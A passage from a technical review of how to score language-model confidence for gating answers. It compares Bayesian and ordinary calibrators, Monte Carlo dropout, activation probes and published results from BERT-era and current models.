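Two marked answers are enough to bring the answer above the threshold, but with a prior variance of 16 it would take three. Much of the caution therefore comes from the prior, which someone has to choose. After a few dozen marked answers, the Bayesian and ordinary versions give almost the same probability.

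Averaging doesn't change the decisions of a gate with a threshold of 0.5, because moderation never moves a probability across 0.5. Averaging matters most at high thresholds, where a fall from 0.88 to 0.78 can change the decision.

It also detects unfamiliar questions only if the features show that they are unfamiliar. Suppose a calibrator's only input is the model's confidence. If that confidence is an ordinary value such as 0.9, the variance will not increase for a question on an entirely new subject, even though the language model may be badly wrong on it.

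*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (Schmaltz, 2025) describes a way to lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs without a posterior. The method compares each input with labelled examples, using a compressed version of the network's internal activations. Starting from the nearest example, it counts how many in a row were predicted correctly and have the same predicted label as the input. This count is q. A second number, d, falls from 1 towards 0 as the nearest example gets further away. Softmax then uses 2 + q as its base instead of e, and multiplies each logit by d.

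With two options, logits of 2 and 0, and q = 8, the top probability is 0.99 when d is 1, 0.76 when d is 0.25 and 0.50 when d is 0. Beyond the largest distance in the labelled data, d is always 0, so the method gives every option the same probability however large the logits are, whereas Bayesian logistic regression has no such cutoff. But the method needs enough labelled examples to make a distant input stand out.

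### Calibration from a handful of marks

Averaging over weights should help most when few marked answers are available, and *CORDIAL* (Wang, Wang and Halgamuge, 2026) tested this. Its models predicted one-to-five-star ratings from product reviews, or rated sentiment on a seven-point scale from transcripts of video clips. Without a calibrator, the models were overconfident and made systematic mistakes, such as predicting one star too few.

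CORDIAL corrects these predictions with five numbers. One is a temperature, two shift and stretch the scale, one sets how widely to spread probability over neighbouring ratings, and one sets how much weight to give the model relative to the overall distribution of ratings. The software averages predictions over 300 likely settings of these numbers, drawn from a Laplace approximation that it then corrects. It also combines the results with those of simpler calibrators, including temperature scaling.

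The main measure was log loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct rating. With 20 marked music reviews, CORDIAL reduced the loss of a model with 7 billion parameters from 1.339 to 0.473, while temperature scaling reduced it to 0.693. The typical probability given to the correct rating rose from 0.26 to 0.62 with CORDIAL and to 0.50 with temperature scaling. Across four models, four sets of texts and five sample sizes from 5 to 100 marks, CORDIAL had the lowest loss of nine calibrators in 76 of 80 comparisons.

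Only part of this advantage comes from Bayesian averaging. Wang and colleagues found that, compared with using the single most probable setting, averaging reduced the loss by up to 0.134 with ten marked answers or fewer, but made no difference with 100 or more. The rest of the advantage comes from the five-number structure and from combining several calibrators. A prior learned from other tasks also helped, by an average of 0.017 on product reviews with five marked answers and 0.003 with 100.

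More flexible calibrators eventually win. A calibrator's extra loss has two parts, a fixed gap δ because its form can't match the truth exactly, and an estimation error of about d/(2n), where d is the number of fitted values and n the number of marks. If a flexible calibrator has D values and no gap, the two break even at

n = (D − d)/(2δ).

For the music reviews, the flexible method has 30 values and CORDIAL has 5. The gap was about 0.018, so the formula predicts a crossover near 700 marks. In the experiment, the flexible method first had a clear lead at 1,000 marks on the music reviews, and at 500, 500 and 2,000 on the other three sets of texts.

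These results are only partly relevant to a gate, which predicts right or wrong. Right and wrong have no neighbouring ratings, so the part of CORDIAL that corrects errors of one star has no equivalent in a gate. The benefit of averaging with ten marks or fewer doesn't depend on the rating scale in the same way, so it is more likely to carry over to a gate with a small calibrator.

### Probes on hidden activations

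A probe is a calibrator whose inputs are the language model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. The model calculates its output probabilities from the final layer's activations, so those activations contain all the information in the probabilities and may well contain more. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations per token in each layer, while a multiple-choice question with four options produces only four relevant probabilities.

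Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, explain why using a model's activations should help more with language models than with ordinary classifiers. If a classifier learns its task perfectly with the usual loss, its predicted probability already captures everything the input reveals about the correct label, so its activations would add nothing. This guarantee doesn't apply to language models, because they learn to predict the next token in all kinds of text, which is a different task from judging whether an answer is correct. The argument doesn't establish how much extra information the activations contain, or whether a small calibrator can extract it.

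Liu and colleagues tested this with a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The table gives the AUROC of the plain probability, of a forest that used only probabilities and entropies, and of a forest that also used activations.

| Model | Plain probability | Forest without activations | Forest with activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.712 | 0.776 | 0.833 |
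| Llama 2 7B | 0.698 | 0.698 | 0.719 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.781 | 0.793 | 0.830 |

About half of Gemma's gain came from learning to use the output probabilities better and half from the activations, while most of Llama 3's gain came from the activations.

Kapoor and colleagues tested a probe, a small neural network that read the language model's last layer. It beat the simpler baselines on MMLU's usual multiple-choice questions. For written answers, without options to choose from, performing well required changing the language model itself, using LoRA adapters trained to predict whether an answer was correct. About 1,000 marked answers were enough to beat the baselines, and the benefit of adding more tailed off after about 5,000. The models in both studies are now old.

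In *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025) fitted two sets of Bayesian linear regressions to the activations of somewhat newer models, one on questions the model had answered correctly and one on those it had got wrong. Each regression predicts how an activation will change from one layer to the next. For a new answer, they check which set predicts the activations better. A logistic regression then combines the most informative of these comparisons, and another adds the highest softmax probability. The table gives AUROC on MMLU, with the softmax probability included in every probe.

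| Model | Softmax alone | Probe on raw activations | Bayesian regressions | Non-Bayesian regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.809 | 0.811 | 0.812 | 0.812 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.650 | 0.829 | 0.829 | 0.830 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.791 | 0.795 | 0.795 | 0.794 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.743 | 0.769 | 0.770 | 0.772 |

The Bayesian regressions ranked answers no better than the ordinary regressions or a probe on raw activations did. Dakhmouche and colleagues had almost 100,000 marked questions for the regressions, and with that many, the posterior should be so narrow that averaging over it changes little. The logistic regression that produced the final score was also not Bayesian. The study is good evidence about linear probes, but it doesn't test Bayesian logistic regression as a calibrator.

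The benefit of probes also varied by model. Qwen3 gained 0.18, SmolLM3 gained 0.03, Llama gained 0.003 and Ministral showed no significant gain. Qwen3's softmax probability was unusually poor at ranking answers, so the probe had much more room to improve on it. Isotonic regression cut that probability's calibration error from 0.258 to 0.013, but it never reverses the order of two answers, so it could not add the missing information about which answers were right.

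Written answers gave more consistent results. On TriviaQA, Dakhmouche and colleagues had each of four models write an answer and then judge it, and fitted a probe to the activations. The probe's AUROC was between 0.871 and 0.896, compared with 0.744 to 0.827 for P(True) and 0.791 to 0.835 for semantic entropy. The comparison did not include the softmax baseline that did well on multiple choice.

A probe can also track how an answer develops across the model's layers. In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) used this to decide whether to run tool calls, which are commands a model sends to other software. A mistaken call might delete a user's files. They decoded the command that each intermediate layer would have produced and measured how closely it resembled the final one. An answer that changes sharply in the last few layers may be less reliable than one that takes shape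 gradually. They then trained a logistic regression or random forest on 1,500 marked examples to combine these similarities with the command's probability.

Subramani and colleagues compared their method, a random forest, with a recalibrated version of the plain probability, which is a stricter test than most. For Llama 3 8B, the smoothed ECE was 0.041 for the recalibrated probability and 0.040 for the forest. The team scored commands by the rule that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes for tests, in which the penalty for a mistake rises with the threshold τ. Across all thresholds, the recalibrated probability averaged 0.110 points per command and the forest 0.144. Since the two were about equally well calibrated, the forest's extra inputs must have helped it choose which commands to release.

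### Hard questions or wrong answers

A probe with a good AUROC may have learned which questions are hard without learning to recognise a wrong answer. If a model gets most tax law questions wrong and most geography questions right, a probe can rank the model's answers fairly well by topic alone. Its scores would then be of little use for telling right answers from wrong ones within tax law.

Kapoor and colleagues tested this by replacing the answers in their training data with incorrect options while keeping the original marks. The marks were now unrelated to the answers shown, so the calibrator could learn only from the questions. It performed about as well as the ordinary probe, though much worse than the LoRA version trained on the real answers. Kapoor and colleagues also fitted calibrators to sentence embeddings, which are general-purpose numerical summaries of a text's meaning, produced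 by other models. These calibrators matched the probe on written answers too. These results suggest that much of what the probe learned was how hard the questions were.

Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, found a similar signal in mathematics. They fitted boosted decision trees to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,000 marked questions from each set of problems. Activations from the end of a solution predicted its correctness best, but those from the first few tokens already did better than chance. The model had written almost none of its reasoning by then, so the early signal probably reflects how hard the problem was. The improvement towards the end suggests the later activations also carry information about the solution.

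A calibrator can use the activations and probabilities of a different model from the one that wrote the answer. Liu and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B's answers on TriviaQA to Gemma 7B and trained a random forest on Gemma's activations and probabilities. The AUROC was 0.925, compared with 0.897 when they used Llama 2's own activations and probabilities. Kapoor and colleagues also found that Mistral 7B could learn to judge Llama 2's answers better than Llama 2 could. A developer could therefore use an open model to decide which of a closed model's answers to trust, as long as someone has marked enough of them. The choice of open model matters, however. When Gemma read Llama 3 8B's answers on MMLU, the AUROC was 0.766, below the 0.781 from Llama 3's plain probability, which needed no training.

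## Whether dropout or a calibrator beats the plain probability

The cleanest way to compare confidence scores is to keep the model's answers fixed and change only the score, so that any difference in results comes from how the scores rank the answers. The best experiments of this kind used BERT, a small language model from 2018. The size of the gains they found won't carry over to current models, but some of the reasons for those gains should.

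### Familiar and unfamiliar questions in one test

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained BERT on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The model gives every stretch of the passage a probability and answers with the most probable one. They tested it on 8,000 questions at a time, half from SQuAD and half from one of five question sets it had not been trained on. It got 81% of the SQuAD questions right, between 40% and 48% on four of the other sets, and 18% on the fifth, SearchQA.

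For dropout, they ran the model with 30 masks and used either the mean or the variance of the chosen answer's probability, counting low variance as high confidence. Their calibrator was a random forest with seven inputs: the five highest probabilities, the length of the passage and the length of the answer. They fitted it on 3,200 marked answers. One version used only answers from SQuAD, while the other took half from an unfamiliar dataset, though never the one used in the test. Two more calibrators used the average probabilities from dropout, with the variance as an extra input. The table gives averages over all 20 pairings of a fitting dataset with a test dataset.

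| Score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain probability (MaxProb) | 48.2% | 21.1% | 0.205 |
| Dropout variance | 24.5% | 15.4% | 0.281 |
| Dropout mean | 57.5% | 29.6% | 0.184 |
| Calibrator, SQuAD marks only | 53.7% | 26.7% | 0.193 |
| Calibrator, SQuAD and unfamiliar marks | 56.1% | 29.4% | 0.185 |
| Calibrator with dropout inputs, SQuAD marks only | 58.4% | 34.3% | 0.178 |
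| Calibrator with dropout inputs, SQuAD and unfamiliar marks | 60.0% | 35.0% | 0.173 |
| Best possible | 74.9% | 66.6% | 0.096 |

The last row follows from the model's accuracy, which was about 60% on the mixed questions. A perfect score would rank every right answer above every wrong one. Releasing answers in that order until a fifth of those released were wrong would give a coverage of 60%/0.8, or about 75%.

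The dropout mean and the calibrator with unfamiliar marks did about equally well. Dropout runs the model 30 times on every question but needs marked answers only to set the threshold, while the calibrator needs 3,200 marked answers once and then adds almost no computation. Their gains partly add up. At 90% accuracy, neither reached 30% coverage alone, but together they reached 35%. At 80% accuracy, even the combination closed less than half of the gap between the plain probability's coverage and the best possible coverage.

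Marked answers from unfamiliar question sets raised coverage at 90% accuracy by 2.7 points when the calibrator had no dropout inputs, but by only 0.7 points when it did. Dropout may already supply some of the same information about which questions are unfamiliar.

A developer with marked examples from an unfamiliar set could also use them to retrain the answering model. Kamath and colleagues concluded that fitting a calibrator is the better use. Their results without dropout support this, since the calibrator reaches 56.1% coverage at 80% accuracy and the retrained model's plain probability reaches 51.8%. With dropout, the two are almost equal at 80% accuracy (60.0% against 59.6%), but the calibrator is still clearly better at 90% (35.0% against 30.4%). If the examples come from the same set as the test questions, retraining is better even without dropout, with an AURC of 0.164 against 0.179.

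### Why the mean worked and the variance failed

At 80% accuracy, the mean gave more than twice the coverage of the variance, although both come from the same 30 passes. This is probably because the variance ignores how high the probability is. If the passes favour different answers, the chosen answer has a low probability in many of them, which lowers its mean. The mean therefore reflects both disagreement between passes and doubt within each pass, while the variance reflects only disagreement.

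A number between 0 and 1 with mean m has a variance of at most m(1 − m), so answers with mean probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95 both have a variance of at most 0.0475. Suppose that across dropout passes, the probability of one answer stays within a few hundredths of 0.95, the probability of a second stays just as close to 0.10, and the probability of a third varies between 0.6 and 0.9. A gate based on variance would release the first two before the third, although the second is probably wrong.

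This happens easily when a passage offers hundreds of possible answers, because the top answer may have a low probability in every pass. On a true-or-false question, the top answer usually has a mean probability of at least 0.5, so variance should be less misleading there. Even in this experiment, ranking answers by variance was better than releasing them in random order, which would have given an AURC of about 0.40. The result is a reason to avoid variance as a score for long lists of options or open answers, with current models as much as with BERT.

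### Where the calibrator's gain came from

The same BERT probability corresponded to different accuracy on the two halves of the test. Among answers with a probability of 0.6, about 80% were right if the question came from SQuAD and about 45% if it came from an unfamiliar set. A gate that uses one threshold for both will withhold SQuAD answers that are more likely to be right than some of the answers it releases for unfamiliar questions.

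The calibrator reduced this mismatch. At 80% accuracy, the model answered about 30 SQuAD questions for every 100 test questions using the plain probability, and about 38 using the calibrator. It answered between 18 and 19 unfamiliar questions with either method, so almost all of the extra answers were to familiar questions that the plain probability had wrongly excluded. The calibrator's advantage nearly disappeared when Kamath and colleagues tested only SQuAD questions or only questions from an unfamiliar set.

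To correct the mismatch, the calibrator needs an input that indicates where a question comes from. Passage length served this purpose because the question sets use passages of different lengths. Removing it cut coverage at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 51.7%, erasing more than half of the calibrator's gain over the plain probability. A chatbot that answers without a passage would need a different input, such as the question's topic or its distance from questions already marked.

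A confidence score needs to do more than recognise unfamiliar questions. Kamath and colleagues trained the same kind of random forest to detect whether a question came from SQuAD, and used its output as the confidence score. Coverage at 80% accuracy fell to 37.9%, well below the coverage achieved with the plain probability, because BERT answered many unfamiliar questions correctly.

The calibrator beat the plain probability in all 20 pairings of fitting and test sets, and by a wider margin when the two sets were similar. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use snippets from web pages, helped each other most. No set helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

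The scoring was imperfect. Kamath and colleagues read 100 TriviaQA answers that the calibrator had released with high confidence but the scoring had marked wrong. In 62 of them, the model had given a valid alternative or a slightly longer or shorter version of the expected answer. Such strict scoring understates how well a gate can perform and trains a calibrator to give good answers low confidence.

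### Gains that vary by task

Varshney and colleagues compared the same kinds of score on 17 datasets and concluded that no method consistently and considerably beat the plain probability. They found small gains on familiar data, almost none on shifted data, and losses on adversarial data, which is built to mislead models that rely on shortcuts. One adversarial set contains pairs of sentences that use mostly the same words in a different order.

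They also used BERT, with 30 dropout masks and a random-forest calibrator, but fitted the calibrator only on familiar data. Each cell of the table gives the AURC for the plain probability, dropout and the calibrator, in that order. In QQP and MRPC, the model must decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in the three sets ending in NLI, whether one sentence follows from another.

| Trained on | Familiar data | Shifted data | Adversarial data |
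|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 0.020 / 0.018 / 0.020 | 0.317 / 0.236 / 0.311 | 0.609 / 0.625 / 0.612 |
| MRPC | 0.061 / 0.054 / 0.062 | 0.405 / 0.382 / 0.398 | 0.639 / 0.656 / 0.650 |
| SQuAD | 0.067 / 0.060 / 0.062 | 0.467 / 0.444 / 0.459 | 0.337 / 0.331 / 0.333 |
| SNLI | 0.028 / 0.025 / 0.026 | 0.233 / 0.238 / 0.225 | 0.324 / 0.325 / 0.330 |
| MNLI | 0.055 / 0.049 / 0.052 | 0.165 / 0.162 / 0.142 | 0.284 / 0.292 / 0.296 |
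| DNLI | 0.074 / 0.067 / 0.039 | 0.536 / 0.537 / 0.524 | 0.519 / 0.532 / 0.529 |

"Almost none" understates the results on shifted data. The calibrator improved on the plain probability in all six rows, though only by about 0.01 on average. Dropout improved on it in four, and reduced the AURC by a quarter for the model trained on QQP.

The calibrator's largest gain was on familiar DNLI data, where it nearly halved the AURC. The model was right 94% of the time when it predicted that the second sentence followed from the first, 91% when it predicted a contradiction, and 76% when it predicted neither. The calibrator's inputs included the predicted label, so it could learn this difference from answers marked right or wrong and lower its score when the model predicted neither.

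The losses on adversarial data matter less than they seem to. QQP and MRPC have only two possible answers, so guessing would give an AURC of about 0.5. The models' AURC was above 0.6 with every score, so even selecting their more confident answers gave worse results on average than guessing would have. Varshney and colleagues attribute dropout's extra loss to the poor accuracy of the individual passes, since averaging many inaccurate predictions doesn't correct them.

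A BERT calibrator that read the full text instead of a few chosen inputs did much worse than the plain probability in most tests. On familiar SQuAD data, its AURC was 0.147, against 0.067 for the plain probability.

### How far the two BERT studies disagree

The two studies agree closely where they overlap. For BERT trained on SQuAD, dropout reduced the AURC by 0.022 in Kamath and colleagues' mixed test and by 0.024 in Varshney and colleagues' test on shifted data. Calibrators fitted only on SQuAD marks reduced it by 0.013 and 0.008, respectively.

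Part of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of measure. Kamath and colleagues emphasised coverage at a fixed accuracy, where the same 0.022 reduction in area appears as a gain of 9 percentage points. If risk rises by a quarter of a point for each extra point of coverage, a score that lowers the whole curve by a little over 2 points lets the gate release about 9 more of every 100 questions before it reaches the same risk limit. An engineer working to a fixed limit on errors would notice that gain, even though the difference in area looks negligible.

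Kamath and colleagues' tests also favoured the calibrator in ways that Varshney and colleagues' tests did not. Varshney and colleagues tested shifted data separately, so the calibrator had no mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions to sort out, and they gave it no shifted data to learn from. They also looked for a method that wins on every task, while Kamath and colleagues studied only questions about passages.

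### Dropout on image classifiers

Dropout did less well on image classifiers. In *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) studied 523 networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They tested dropout with 30 passes on 11 of them: three compact MobileNets and eight versions of VGG, an older and larger design. Dropout lowered AUROC in all 11, by 0.007 to 0.023. For example, the AUROC of VGG16 fell from 0.868 to 0.850. Accuracy hardly changed.

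This comparison added dropout but also changed the confidence score, from the highest softmax probability to the entropy of the averaged prediction. With 1,000 classes, entropy also reflects hundreds of unlikely options, whose probabilities may have little to do with whether the top one is right. Without a test of entropy from a single ordinary pass, we can't tell how much of the loss came from dropout. Galil and colleagues also report that dropout did well at a different task, detecting images from classes absent from the training data.

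Temperature scaling usually improved AUROC on the same networks. It tended to raise AUROC when the fitted temperature was below 1 and lower it when the temperature was above 1. A calibrator with one parameter was therefore more useful for ranking than 30 dropout passes, at least for these classifiers.

### Calibrators on current models

Recent studies of larger models compare calibrators with simpler scores but do not test dropout in the answering model. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (Nguyen, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The plain score was the average log probability of the answer's tokens. The calibrator was a logistic regression that used only an embedding of the question as input and was fitted on 1,000 marked questions from MMLU-Pro.

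| Model | MMLU-Pro: plain | MMLU-Pro: calibrator | TriviaQA: plain | TriviaQA: calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.714 | 0.664 | 0.828 | 0.564 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.650 | 0.662 | 0.800 | 0.512 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.678 | 0.676 | 0.717 | 0.562 |

On the kind of question it was fitted on, the calibrator matched the plain probability for two models and did worse for the third. On TriviaQA it was close to guessing. Nguyen concludes that a calibrator of this kind learns which exam topics are hard, and that this doesn't help with other questions. But the calibrator wasn't given the answer or its probability, while softmax probabilities were the most important inputs to Kamath and colleagues' calibrator. Removing them cut that calibrator's coverage at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 24.6%. Nguyen's experiment is good evidence against replacing the plain probability with a calibrator, but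 it doesn't show what a calibrator could add to that probability.

A calibrator given both the question and the answer can transfer much better if its training data are varied. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on graded answers to 20 benchmarks from seven language models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. When they left five benchmarks at a time out of training, AUROC averaged 0.875 on those benchmarks, against 0.877 on the ones included. The calibrator also worked on 13 models whose answers were not in its training data, with AUROCs from 0.783 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.863 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

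Some of this success comes from telling hard benchmarks from easy ones. When Hayes and colleagues pooled all 20 benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.863, but it averaged 0.793 within single benchmarks and was only 0.653 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They also gave the calibrator the name of the answering model and the name of the benchmark, which a gate would not have in ordinary use. Without these two names, the pooled AUROC was 0.813.

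Hayes and colleagues tested directly whether the calibrator could recognise wrong answers. They took 397 questions that some of the models had answered correctly and others incorrectly, and compared only answers to the same question. The AUROC was 0.726, whereas a calibrator that judged only the difficulty of the question would have scored 0.5. This improves on the text-reading calibrator of 2022, but the models and training data have changed so much that it is hard to identify a single cause.

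The calibrator's probabilities transferred to new models less well than its ranking of answers. On four open models whose answers were not in the training data, calibration error was between 0.21 and 0.30. Refitting with about 100 marked answers from each model reduced it to between 0.05 and 0.08. A developer could therefore start with a calibrator fitted on other models' answers, but would still need to mark some of their own model's answers before using costs to set a threshold.

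Variety in the training data probably explains much of the difference between Nguyen's result and this one. *VERDI* (2026), which scores the verdicts of language models that judge other text, is consistent with this. Its weights fitted on a single kind of task mostly gave an AUROC of 0.63 or less on other kinds, though weights fitted on fact-checking reached 0.761 on one of them.

None of this shows that Pinocchio beats the plain probability. Most of the commercial models it was tested on do not return token probabilities, so Hayes and colleagues compared it mainly with the confidence that the models stated in words, which had an AUROC of 0.610. They applied dropout only to the calibrator, not to the models that wrote the answers, and five passes gave the same AUROC as a single pass, 0.859.

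### The missing test of Bayesian logistic regression

No published study appears to have compared Bayesian logistic regression, used as a calibrator, with logit confidence and Monte Carlo dropout on the same answers. The closest comparison for current models is by Ma and colleagues, who tested token probabilities, P(True), dropout and recalibration on mathematics problems.

*Toward Ethical AI Through Bayesian Uncertainty in Neural Question Answering* (Di Sipio, 2025) used Bayesian logistic regression to choose answers rather than to judge them. The regression took its inputs from DistilBERT and had about 7,000 weights, but the dataset had only 30 questions, so the posterior must have come mostly from the prior. One question is also mislabelled, with Kyoto marked as the capital of Japan.

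Di Sipio's larger experiment used BERT on CommonsenseQA, reduced to three options per question. It compared the softmax probabilities from the single best set of final-layer weights with an average over 30 samples from a Laplace approximation. The average gave slightly higher accuracy at reduced coverage. This slightly favours Bayesian averaging over a plain probability, but the experiment did not include dropout or a separate calibrator.

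The other evidence is indirect. Kamath and colleagues found that ordinary logistic regression made a slightly worse calibrator than the random forest. With 3,200 marked answers, a Bayesian version of that regression would have given almost the same probabilities. Dakhmouche and colleagues got better results from Bayesian regressions than from the highest softmax probability, but ordinary regressions did equally well. Neither study tested Bayesian averaging where it should help most, with few marked answers or on topics those answers don't cover.

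### An experiment that would settle the question

The experiment needs a current model with public weights, because dropout requires access to them. The model would answer about 20,000 questions once each, and researchers would calculate every score for those answers. Half the questions should come from subjects represented in the marked data and half from other subjects, mixed together as they would be in use.

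The ordinary and Bayesian regressions should use the same inputs, such as the log-odds of the answer's probability, the answer's highest token entropy and length, and the question's distance from the nearest marked question. A large distance would suggest an unfamiliar subject. Researchers would fit both regressions on 20, 100 and 1,000 marks, with and without some from a third group of subjects, and repeat each fit on many random samples.

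Dropout should also be fairly compared with ordinary sampling. Many current models have no dropout layers, so researchers could train an adapter with dropout, leave dropout on, and average the probability of the fixed answer over ten passes. One calibrator should receive this average, and another should receive the agreement among ten ordinary samples from the same adapted model with dropout off. Dropout would be worth the extra computation only if it added coverage beyond what those samples provide.

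Each gate should set its threshold using only the marked answers. Kamath and colleagues read their coverage figures from the test results, which a developer can't do in advance. The comparison should then report both the actual error rate and the coverage, separately for familiar and unfamiliar subjects. If a gate releases 5,000 answers and 10% are wrong, the standard error of that rate is about 0.4 percentage points, so a difference of 2 points between gates would be clear. The comparison would show a benefit from Bayesian averaging if, with 20 or 100 marked answers, it kept the error rate on unfamiliar subjects near the target while ordinary regression with the same coverage exceeded that target.

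## Whether a well-calibrated score also separates right from wrong

In the first section's ten-answer example, giving every answer a confidence of 0.60 produced a calibration error of zero but an AUROC of 0.5. A gate using this score releases every answer if its threshold is 0.60 or below and none if the threshold is higher, so the score doesn't help in choosing between answers.

A different score gives 0.90 to 500 of 1,000 answers and 0.30 to the other 500. If 450 of the first group and 150 of the second are right, this score is perfectly calibrated too. But its AUROC is 0.81, and a threshold of 0.80 lets through 500 answers, of which 10% are wrong.

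The Brier score differs between the two calibrated scores. If a is the model's accuracy, a constant confidence of a has a Brier score of a(1 − a), which is 0.24 here. A perfectly calibrated score improves on this by exactly the variance of its confidences. That variance is 0.09 for the two-level score, so its Brier score is 0.15. A calibrated score is therefore useful to a gate only if its confidences vary.

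### Six scores on the same mathematics problems

Ma and colleagues, whose work on recalibration came up earlier, compared token probabilities, P(True) and dropout on the same answers from two Llama models, two Qwen3 models and a DeepSeek model. The test problems were 1,319 from GSM8K, 300 from SVAMP (also school arithmetic) and 400 from GSMHard (a version of GSM8K with larger numbers). Each model wrote out its reasoning and then a final number.

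Four of the scores were the arithmetic and geometric means of this one response's token probabilities, taken first over the full text, including the reasoning, and then over the final number alone. Computing P(True) required another pass through the model.

For dropout, the team switched dropout on and ran the model repeatedly over the same reasoning and answer. They calculated BALD, the measure of disagreement between passes, at each token of the final number. They took 1 − BALD as the confidence at each token, set negative values to 0, and averaged the results. This conversion is convenient but arbitrary, because it depends on the unit used to measure disagreement. The 0.29 nats in the earlier BALD example gives a confidence of 0.71, but the same disagreement measured in bits gives 0.58.

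The table gives the ECE on GSMHard.

| Model | Accuracy | Full text, arithmetic | Full text, geometric | Final number, arithmetic | P(True) | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.0% | 0.457 | 0.320 | 0.622 | 0.333 | 0.152 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.8% | 0.636 | 0.597 | 0.725 | 0.251 | 0.078 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 32.0% | 0.588 | 0.556 | 0.637 | 0.634 | 0.102 |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.0% | 0.144 | 0.128 | 0.190 | 0.183 | 0.028 |
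| Qwen3 4B | 70.1% | 0.266 | 0.256 | 0.298 | 0.285 | 0.188 |

BALD had the lowest ECE for every model on GSMHard, but in only one of the ten tests on the easier sets, where a full-text mean was usually best. Across all 15 tests, the arithmetic mean over the full text had a lower ECE than either score computed from the final number.

A confidence score based on the final number works poorly because the reasoning before it has usually already determined that number. For both Qwen3 models, the ECE of this score is almost exactly the error rate, such as 0.190 for a model that got 19.0% wrong, which happens when nearly every answer has a confidence close to 1. Uncertainty appears earlier in the response. When Ma and colleagues plotted the average token probability over the course of a response, the curves for right and wrong responses started together and then diverged. But these curves are group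 averages, so they don't show how much individual responses overlap.

Ma and colleagues also suggest that the geometric mean did well on GSMHard because it reacts more to unlikely tokens, which may be signs of a mistake. A simpler explanation is that a geometric mean can never exceed the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, so it reduces the ECE of any model that is overconfident throughout. On GSM8K, where Llama 3.1's arithmetic mean was already close to its accuracy, switching to the geometric mean raised the ECE from 0.053 to 0.117.

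### What tuning the dropout rate does

BALD levelled off after about five passes, so it takes roughly five times the computation of a single pass. The team also chose a dropout rate of 0.10, 0.15 or 0.20 separately for each model and set of problems, using 100 marked answers each time.

Tuning the dropout rate largely sets the overall level of confidence. More dropout creates more disagreement, which lowers 1 − BALD for every answer. On the tuning problems for Llama 3.1 8B, raising the rate from 0.10 to 0.20 cut the ECE on GSMHard from 0.308 to 0.141 but increased it on GSM8K from 0.159 to 0.576. The results differ because calibrated confidence has to match accuracy, and the model is usually wrong on GSMHard but usually right on GSM8K. A gate that receives both easy and hard problems would have to use one rate for all of them or first classify each problem as easy or hard.

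The 100 marks also gave BALD an advantage over the other scores in the table, which were not tuned. A developer could have used the same marks to measure Llama's accuracy on GSMHard and assigned that number to every answer as its confidence. This constant score would typically have had an ECE of about 0.04, well below BALD's 0.152, but would have been useless for gating.

When the team recalibrated all the scores with isotonic regression, BALD lost its lead. BALD's ECE was 0.122 for Llama 3.1 8B on GSMHard, while the other five scores had ECEs between 0.055 and 0.065. BALD also had the highest ECE of the six for Llama 3.2 3B and the DeepSeek model.

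### A rough check on separation

Ma and colleagues describe the full-text scores as discriminative, but they report no AUROC or other measure of ranking in their main results or appendix. *On Calibration of Modern Language Models*, a conference abstract that appears to describe an earlier version of the study, also claims better calibration for dropout and doesn't mention ranking. The ECE table therefore can't show which score would be best for deciding when to trust an answer.

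The Brier scores in the appendix allow a rough check. A Brier score is the variance of the errors (confidence minus outcome) plus the square of the average error. Subtracting the square of the ECE removes the penalty for confidence that is too high or too low overall. If confidence is too high in some bins and too low in others, this subtracts too much and makes the result look better than it should. The table shows the results on GSMHard (lower is better) beside the Brier score of a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy.

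| Model | Constant | Full text, geometric | Final number, arithmetic | P(True) | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.228 | 0.197 | 0.219 | 0.208 | 0.229 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.191 | 0.182 | 0.186 | 0.166 | 0.190 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 0.218 | 0.214 | 0.214 | 0.216 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.154 | 0.147 | 0.154 | 0.150 | 0.147 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.210 | 0.192 | 0.209 | 0.205 | 0.213 |

The geometric mean over the full text beats the constant for all five models, which suggests that right answers tended to score higher than wrong ones. BALD clearly beats the constant only for Qwen3 8B and does worse for three models. So although BALD has the lowest ECE in every row of the first table, it may be among the weakest scores for gating.

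This is only a hint, because with 400 problems most of the Brier scores are uncertain by 0.02 to 0.05 in either direction. A score can also rank answers well but do badly on this check if its values are too spread out. An AUROC calculated from the original answers would settle whether the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Recalibration and transfer

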